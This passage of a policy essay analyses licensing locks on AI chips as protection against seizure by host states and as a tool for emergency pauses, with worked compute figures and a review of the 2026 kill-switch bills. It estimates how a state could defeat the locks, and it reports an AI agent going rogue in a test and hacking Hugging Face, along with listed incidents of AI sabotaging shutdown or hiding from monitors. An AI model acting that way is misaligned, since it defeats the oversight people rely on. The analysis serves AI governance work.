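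The length of the license term matters more here than it does for smuggling. Smuggled chips can run for months before anyone notices, but the authority would hear of an open seizure within hours, so almost all of the time the chips kept running after that would be due to the license. A government could also choose when to seize the chips, and would presumably do it just after a renewal, so the authority should plan for 37 days instead of the 27-day average.

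A government could try to hide the takeover by forcing the staff to keep requesting renewals. The chips would pass every location check because they would not have moved. To guard against this, the authority could require a second approval from the operator's employees in another country, who would notice if their colleagues stopped answering freely.

Deterrence also depends on why the government wants the chips. If it seized them to punish an American company or to gain leverage, it wouldn't need them to run, because the company would still have lost hardware worth billions of dollars.

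### How much computing the host gets first

Thirty-seven days is a short time for one chip but a long time for a large cluster. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. In 37 days, or about 3.2 million seconds, 100,000 such chips would perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.2 million = about 1.3 × 10^26 operations.

That is above the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Petrie and Aarne, Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a leading open model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s over 54 days. The seized cluster could do the same amount of computation in about nine days.

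| Seized cluster | Longest running time | Operations at 40% | Equivalent Llama 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 | 0.8 |
| 100,000 chips | 37 days | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 chips | 7 days | 2.4 × 10^26 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 chips | 37 days | 1.3 × 10^27 | 43 |

In 37 days, the 100,000-chip cluster would still do only about an eighth of the computing of a 100-day run on the largest data center of June 2025, which had the computing power of 300,000 H100s. But a million-chip site, about the size planned for Stargate UAE, would exceed that run before its licenses lapsed. The same license term therefore protects less as sites grow, and the authority would have to shorten it to keep the risk constant.

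These figures are upper limits because they assume the host has engineers, data and working software on the first day. The host would also lose chips to breakdowns. Meta's run had 466 interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a 100,000-chip run would have about 2,000 in 37 days. If each one forced an eight-chip server to restart, and the servers used challenge-response licensing, 16,000 chips would be out of use by the end because the authority wouldn't sign new licenses for them. The host could avoid much of this disruption by running a finished model instead of training one, since separate copies don't have to wait for one another.

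Seven-day licenses would limit the damage from a seizure, but they would be risky for lawful users during a war. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the attacks. The authority might want long terms so that chips would keep working if communications were cut, but a war is also when a government is most likely to take over a data center.

### Could a state break the lock?

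Petrie's 2024 firmware design is aimed at smugglers, and the 2025 hardware design at a secret $1 billion project. Neither is mainly intended to stop a state that openly attacks chips in its possession. Petrie warns that a state might also have helped design or manufacture the chips, or might know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography.

After a seizure, the host would be this kind of attacker. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state openly breaking its commitments could assign thousands of technical experts to find flaws. If the experts found one in the licensing software, they could probably exploit it on every chip. A physical attack would take longer because they would have to repeat it on each chip.

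Suppose a machine could disable one of Petrie's security blocks every second without damaging the chip. If 100,000 chips each had 10,000 blocks, a hundred machines running continuously would need about 116 days to disable all one billion, or half that if disabling half the blocks were enough. The delay would be useful but temporary. The host could also lawfully buy chips of the same model and practice on them for years before the seizure.

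Evidence of tampering is less useful against seizure by a host state than under an international agreement. Ansari argues that protection against states should aim to make attacks detectable, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of impossible. That could deter a state that wanted to cheat in secret, but not one that has just expelled the operator and is no longer hiding its actions.

Even a lock that eventually fails is somewhat useful, because chips lose their importance quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. If the host needed two years to unlock its chips, their share of that total would have fallen by about four fifths. But the authority can't know in advance how long a state would need, and the lock won't deter a host that thinks it has found a quick way to unlock the chips.

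### What else the host could take

If the data center runs an advanced model, a license doesn't stop the host state from copying the model's weights, which may be more valuable than the chips. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a single one-terabyte drive. Once the host has a usable copy, it can run the model on other chips after the seized ones halt.

Stealing weights is also much easier than restoring a cluster. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract sensitive data, but thousands or millions to evade licensing. Encryption protects weights more directly than licensing does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests encrypting weights before they leave a protected device, possibly so that only particular other devices can decrypt them. An operator could add this to licensed chips, but it would be a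 separate system with its own keys. The operator could also keep its most valuable models out of the country.

Licenses reduce only one part of what a host government could gain from a seizure. It could detain engineers or pressure them to work for it, and their knowledge wouldn't expire with the licenses. It would also keep the building, the power supply and the cooling equipment, which it could use for replacement chips if another supplier would sell them.

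### The comparison with chipmaking machines

A similar plan reportedly exists for Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC is its customer. Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the two companies have ways to disable the machines if China invades. The Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, which carries more of the same report, adds that ASML reassured Dutch officials that it could do this remotely.

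Remotely shutting down ASML's machines would serve the same purpose as licensing chips, which is to make a captured facility less useful to whoever captures it. But unlike a license's expiry, a remote shutdown depends on a signal, so an invader might block it by cutting the connection first. If the signal got through, ASML could shut a machine down immediately, while a licensed cluster might run for another month.

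The political situation also differs. TSMC would be helping to disable its own equipment to keep it from an invader, so its interests align with ASML's. In the Gulf, the lock would protect American interests against the customer's own government, so the Taiwanese plan is weak evidence that Gulf buyers would accept licenses. They might accept them more readily as protection against a foreign invader, if the host government could itself ask the authority to stop renewals.

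### Why a host might refuse

A license that protects against seizure also gives whoever controls renewals a way to put pressure on the host state. They could threaten to stop the country's chips over oil prices, a diplomatic vote or a trade dispute, even if nobody had misused them, or refuse renewal as part of sanctions on the whole country. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, yet G42's permission to buy chips still has an expiry date. An operating license would extend that uncertainty from future purchases to chips G42 had already paid for.

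Host states already depend on foreign companies to some extent. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie et al., 2025) reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States and concluded that building locally doesn't guarantee digital sovereignty if a foreign company runs the site. American operators give the US government some influence over installed chips. A host can end that influence by expelling the operators, but expelling them wouldn't end its dependence on a license authority.

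A host that disliked the terms would have few other suppliers to turn to. Lawfare's 2025 article *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argued that only the United States could provide high-end chips at scale, because export controls on chipmaking tools limited the quantity and quality of Chinese ones. That gives the United States leverage to demand licenses now, but doing so would also give Gulf states a reason to support competitors. Leber and colleagues see signs of such hedging in Emirati investment in a Paris data center whose main tenant is the French AI company Mistral.

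### Sharing control of renewals

One compromise is to give the host a say in renewals, but its effect depends on how many signatures a renewal requires. If either the United States or the UAE could renew a license alone, the UAE could keep seized chips running. If both had to sign, the United States could still stop the chips by refusing to renew.

Adding a third signer could prevent either government from controlling renewals alone. Each license could require two of three signatures, from the United States, the UAE and a neutral body. After a seizure, the United States and the neutral body would refuse to sign, and the UAE couldn't renew alone. If the United States refused because of an unrelated dispute, the UAE and the neutral body could renew without it. The neutral body would have to keep its key outside the UAE and resist pressure from both governments. The United States would also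 have to accept that it could be outvoted, which may be the hardest part to negotiate.

Aarne and Petrie consider a different kind of balance, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing licenses. Each bloc would then have a reason not to abuse this power. The UAE has no comparable power over chips in the United States, so this balance doesn't currently fit the Gulf. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a bloc that designed another's license mechanism could leave deliberate flaws in it. A host would therefore want its own experts to inspect the design, but the inspection might also help them find a way to bypass the mechanism.

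A guaranteed minimum term would give the host more certainty but weaken the protection against seizure. If every license lasted a year, 100,000 seized chips could do about ten times as much work as they could in 37 days. A permanent slow mode would also weaken the protection. A million-chip site guaranteed 10% of normal speed could do the work of 100,000 full-speed chips indefinitely.

It would be better to put the guarantee in a contract and keep the licenses short. The authority could promise to renew for five years unless one of a few listed events occurred, such as the host expelling the operator's staff. It could place money with a third party to compensate the host for a wrongful refusal to renew. An arbitration panel would settle disputes, and the authority would keep issuing seven-day licenses during the hearing as long as the operator still controlled the site. If the host had expelled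 the operator, renewals would stop at once and the panel would decide afterward whether they should resume.

Licenses protect best against seizure when a foreign company runs the data center, because its expulsion is easy to recognize. If G42 owns and runs a cluster, the Emirati government could redirect the chips without expelling anyone. The agreement would then have to define forbidden uses, and the authority would need evidence of what the chips were computing before it could refuse to renew their licenses.

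## Mass non-renewal as an emergency pause or a sanction

An authority that can refuse renewals at one seized data center can refuse them everywhere. In mass non-renewal, it stops signing licenses for a whole class of chips, whether or not their owners have done anything wrong, and lets the chips lapse. It might do this for any of three purposes:

- **Domestic emergency stop:** one government halts the chips under its own authority because an AI system has become dangerous.
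- **Agreed international pause:** several governments halt or restrict AI work together, for months or years.
- **Sanction:** the authority refuses every chip in one country in order to change its government's behavior.

An emergency stop has to take effect quickly, while a pause has to last and cover rivals. A sanction has to affect one country without affecting others, and it works best if the threat alone is enough to change that country's behavior.

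### What the proposals would stop

Petrie (2024) suggests that if very dangerous capabilities appeared in a leading AI system, regulators could delay new licenses for chips in general. They would choose the number of licenses per chip to limit paperwork for owners while still being able to halt chips in an emergency.

Ananthi Al Ramiah and seven colleagues, one of them from the campaign group PauseAI, propose a larger plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Their "Compute Pause Button" would combine laws, registries and technical limits to prevent anyone from training a model with more than a chosen amount of computing. One of the technical limits is an operating license, under which a national regulator or treaty body would give each chip a budget of operations and could refuse to renew it when the risk rose. The paper rates licensing firmware as easy to introduce but not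 very resistant to tampering.

Licenses are a clumsy way to stop large training runs. The group gives 10^25 operations as an example ceiling. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed does about 10^21 operations in 30 days, so 10,000 H100s with ordinary 30-day licenses could reach the ceiling without any chip exceeding its own budget. To prevent the run, the authority would have to refuse licenses to enough of those chips, which would also stop any other work on them.

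*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22, and let people keep using existing AI. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

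The MIRI plan doesn't depend on operating licenses. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips, while the coalition developed tamper-resistant controls to build into them. Another MIRI paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), rates the technological readiness of data center controls as high, meaning that no technical hurdles remain, and that of controls built into chips as low, meaning that no working prototypes exist. Governments that wanted a pause soon would therefore have to rely on inspectors. Licenses could help later by stopping chips removed from a monitored facility.

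### How a fleet would go dark

Suppose a government refuses all renewals from today, and its chips follow the earlier schedule of 30-day licenses renewed every 20 days, with a week's grace and renewal dates spread evenly. As in a long outage, the first chips stop on day 17 and the last on day 37. Between those dates, the share of the fleet that has stopped by day *t* is (*t* − 17) ÷ 20.

The table compares this schedule with the ones suggested earlier for high-risk and trusted sites:

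| Days after the decision | High-risk sites, 7-day licenses | 30-day licenses | Trusted sites, 60-day licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | All stopped | None | None |
| 17 | All | None | None |
| 22 | All | A quarter | None |
| 27 | All | Half | None |
| 32 | All | Three quarters | None |
| 37 | All | All | None |
| 64 | All | All | Half |
| 74 | All | All | All |

These figures assume that chips run constantly and that nobody has saved any licenses. They also show a conflict between fighting smuggling and preparing for an emergency. Long license terms make sense at trusted domestic sites if the worry is theft. But most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so long terms there would make an American emergency stop slowest where most of the chips are.

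A fleet can also do a lot of computation before its licenses expire. On the 30-day schedule, chips run for an average of 27 days after the decision not to renew. In that time, a million H100s at 40% of peak speed would do about 9 × 10^26 operations, nine times the 2023 executive order's threshold for reporting a training run.

Operators could reserve their still-licensed chips for the work they cared about most. A company with 100,000 chips could keep moving a 10,000-chip training run onto the chips with the newest licenses. A tenth of its chips would still be running on day 35, so the run could continue at full size until then. A hospital's cloud provider could keep its scan-reading service going in the same way, which is a point in favor of staggered renewals. But the authority couldn't allow this without also letting the training run continue.

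A 37-day delay matters little in a two-year pause, since it is about 5% of the total. Expiry also suits a long pause because the authority doesn't have to keep finding chips or sending them commands. But the delay would make expiry useless against an AI system that was already breaking into computers. Licenses short enough to stop such a system within an hour would also stop every lawful user whenever the authority's servers were down for more than an hour.

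### Faster ways to stop an AI system

An emergency shutdown order could instead go to whoever is able to carry it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a November guide from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sorts such measures by "intervention level", from the hardware and buildings that AI needs up to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organization with the technical control to carry out the order, which may not be the company that developed the model.

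A measure at any level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one internet address or cut off many, and a data center can disconnect one chip or the entire site. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend finding out where the incident is coming from and then choosing the least disruptive measure that will end it. The table applies their approach to a few measures and adds non-renewal:

| Measure | Who carries it out | Likely speed | What keeps running |
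|---|---|---|---|
| Close a user's access to a model | Company offering the model | Minutes | The model, for everyone else |
| Cut a site's network connection | Network or data center operator | Minutes | All computing inside the site |
| Switch off a site's chips | Data center operator | Minutes | Copies of the model at other sites |
| Refuse all renewals | License authority | 17–37 days on the 30-day schedule | Chips that don't need licenses |

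The faster measures work only if someone knows where the system is running and the people there obey. When a malicious customer misuses a commercial model, the company can close the account. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that responding to an AI agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge would take a broader combination of measures and more coordination. Barnett and colleagues think an AI system confined to data centers would be fairly straightforward to shut down, but they aren't sure it would be technically possible to shut down one that had spread to personal computers. The drastic options they list for further study include turning off parts of the electrical grid. Operating licenses on accelerators wouldn't help in that case, because personal computers don't need a license to run.

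Licenses could still keep chips off after a fast shutdown. In both of Petrie's main designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. If a government ordered data centers to switch off their chips and refused renewals on the same day, a chip with no spare license would stay off even if its owner wanted to restart it. Each spare license would add 5.8 days of use in Petrie's example. Combining the two measures works better than either alone, but an operator who ignored the shutdown order could keep running its chips until their licenses lapsed.

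### Chips that a pause would miss

If the American government refused all renewals today, no chips would stop working, because no accelerator on the market appears to need an operating license. Even after a licensing scheme began, older chips would remain outside it for years. Suppose that every new chip needed a license from some date, no old chips were retired or given licensing firmware, and total computing power kept growing 2.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for installed Nvidia chips. Old chips would then provide 43% of total computing power after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three.

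The falling percentage is a little misleading, because the old chips could still do as much work as before. Developers trained and ran most of the leading models of 2025 and 2026 on chips like these. A pause would therefore have to include inspecting the largest older clusters or ordering them shut down, at least until their chips wore out.

Rival chipmakers are a harder problem, because a country that expected an American pause could buy Huawei's chips instead. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they thought the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. A domestic stop that took 37 days to complete could therefore use up a fifth of the six months gained by pausing alone. That is a good reason to use domestic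 non-renewal for a particular danger and to leave long pauses to an agreement that covers other countries' chips.

### Lawful users and exemptions

Mass non-renewal would stop a cancer researcher's chips along with the ones running a dangerous model. It could also stop the response to the emergency, because security teams now use AI to find and fix software flaws and would need it most while a hostile system was exploiting those flaws.

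The authority could keep renewing licenses for essential services, but exempting even a small share of chips could leave a lot of computing power available. If it exempted 5% of ten million H100-class chips, those 500,000 chips could do about 1.7 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, enough for a very large training run if their owners could combine them. The authority could reduce this risk by exempting chips only in small groups with slow outside connections, as in the degraded modes discussed earlier.

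The right exemption also depends on the danger. If governments fear what the next training run will produce, they can let existing models keep running, as the MIRI agreement would. If a dangerous model already exists, that exemption would defeat the purpose by letting it run. Either way, someone has to check how exempt chips are used.

### A sanction on one country

A slow shutdown is less of a drawback in a sanction. If the authority announced that it would stop renewing licenses in a country, the government there would have 17 days before any chip stopped working, and then 5% of the fleet would stop each day. If the two sides settled their dispute on day 16, the authority could resume renewals and no one would have lost any computing. Unlike an ordinary trade embargo, which stops future deliveries, this sanction would gradually disable chips that the country had already paid for.

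A sanction would be hard to target, however. The registry records where each chip is, so the authority could refuse to renew the license of every chip in the sanctioned country. But some of those chips would belong to foreign companies, and the government's own researchers could rent computing power abroad. The hospitals and small firms least able to move their work abroad would probably suffer most. As with leverage over a single host state, the threat would also push other customers toward rival suppliers.

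### What owners would do once they believed the threat

A credible threat of mass non-renewal gives chip owners a reason to prepare for it. Signed usage reports would limit how many licenses they could save up, but wouldn't stop a company from stockpiling older chips that need no license. Such purchases would probably surge after a government announced the scheme and before it took effect, so keeping that period short would help.

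Building new unlicensed chips would take longer. Barnett and colleagues note that production depends on a few dozen highly advanced factories, and they rate monitoring for new factory construction as technologically ready. Producing modern chips secretly would therefore be hard, though a large country could do it openly. Their paper also outlines a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips, which rival states could verify more easily than what existing chips were computing. This would complement non-renewal by keeping the stock of unlicensed chips from growing.

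Owners might also rush to finish models before their licenses ran out. The authority could hardly keep its decision secret, since on the 30-day schedule it would refuse to renew licenses for a twentieth of the fleet on the first day. Every developer would know it had between 17 and 37 days left. A reckless developer might skip safety tests to finish in time, though a cautious one would save its work. Governments could reduce this danger by banning large training runs on the day they stopped renewals and having inspectors enforce the ban until the licenses expired.

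### The kill-switch proposals of 2026

American politicians took up emergency shutdowns in 2026, but mostly for AI models. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on July 23, days after OpenAI said that one of its AI agents had gone rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of the AI company Hugging Face (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

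The bill covers companies that offer others access to an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off users and shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include:

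- an AI system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- an AI system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

A company under an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If it defied the order, it could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

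The bill might not have covered the incident that preceded it. It excludes behavior during structured testing, and the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lawyers could argue that an attack on an outside company is no longer part of a test. But the bill also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and that limit would be harder to get around. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

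California is working on its own version. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft AI safety rules, including a kill switch from a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The order created no shutdown power itself, but the recommendations it asked for came out on November 18. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Legislators would still have to pass them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

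Neither Lieu's bill nor the California measures that Newsroom America describes require a mechanism in chips. Orders under these proposals would go to AI companies, which could carry them out in minutes. This suits an emergency better than licensing would, as long as the company obeys and still controls the system. Such an order would not stop a stolen model running on smuggled chips. Of these proposals, only Bill Foster's planned licensing bill would apply to hardware.

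### Who should decide

Half of American adults say AI development should be paused, according to a poll cited in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026). But Frazier warns that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, or when that would be justified. Lieu's bill gives the decision to one official, who must consult two others, but they can't veto the order. All three answer to the president, so a president who wanted to punish an AI company would meet little resistance inside the government.

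Requiring several regulators to sign each license would spread the power, but the law has to set the number of signatures carefully, because regulators impose a pause by declining to sign. With nine regulators, the possibilities include:

| Signatures each license needs | Regulators who can impose a pause | Regulators who can keep chips running |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
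| 9 | 1 | 9 |

If each license needed six signatures, as in the earlier example, a minority of regulators could stop every chip by refusing to sign. If it needed five, only a majority could stop the chips, and only a majority could keep them running. That looks best for a domestic scheme, although a thief would need one fewer key. An empty seat would count as a refusal, so a government could cause a pause by leaving posts unfilled. To prevent this, the law should name a substitute for each regulator.

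An international pause makes it harder to choose who signs the licenses. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of the United States and China and add other members as needed, since a small council can act faster. If every license needed both countries' signatures, neither could end a pause early by restarting its own chips. But either could also halt both countries' chips by refusing to sign, even over an unrelated dispute. If each country signed only for its own chips, neither could halt the other's, but each would have to trust inspectors to confirm that the other hadn't restarted its chips during a pause.

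The two countries could avoid the worst deadlocks by agreeing to keep signing licenses for existing, approved uses even when they disagreed about everything else. They would then need both signatures only for chips that train new models. Inspectors would still have to confirm which chips were used for training.

Because licenses take time to run out, others can review a decision not to renew them before it does much harm. Under Lieu's bill, a company has two days to ask for reconsideration and the Secretary has five days to answer. If a licensing law used the same timetable, the answer would come by day 7, ten days before the first chip stopped on the 30-day schedule. The bill also gives a company 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but by then every chip would have been off for more than three weeks. A licensing law should therefore require a court to rule within 17 days.

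The law also needs a rule for ending a pause. Once renewals stop, the chips stay off until someone signs new licenses, so officials could prolong a pause by doing nothing. The law could make every pause expire after, say, 90 days unless a larger majority voted to extend it. In case regulators still refused to sign, a court could hold the emergency licenses described earlier, or its own signing key, and use them once the legal limit passed.
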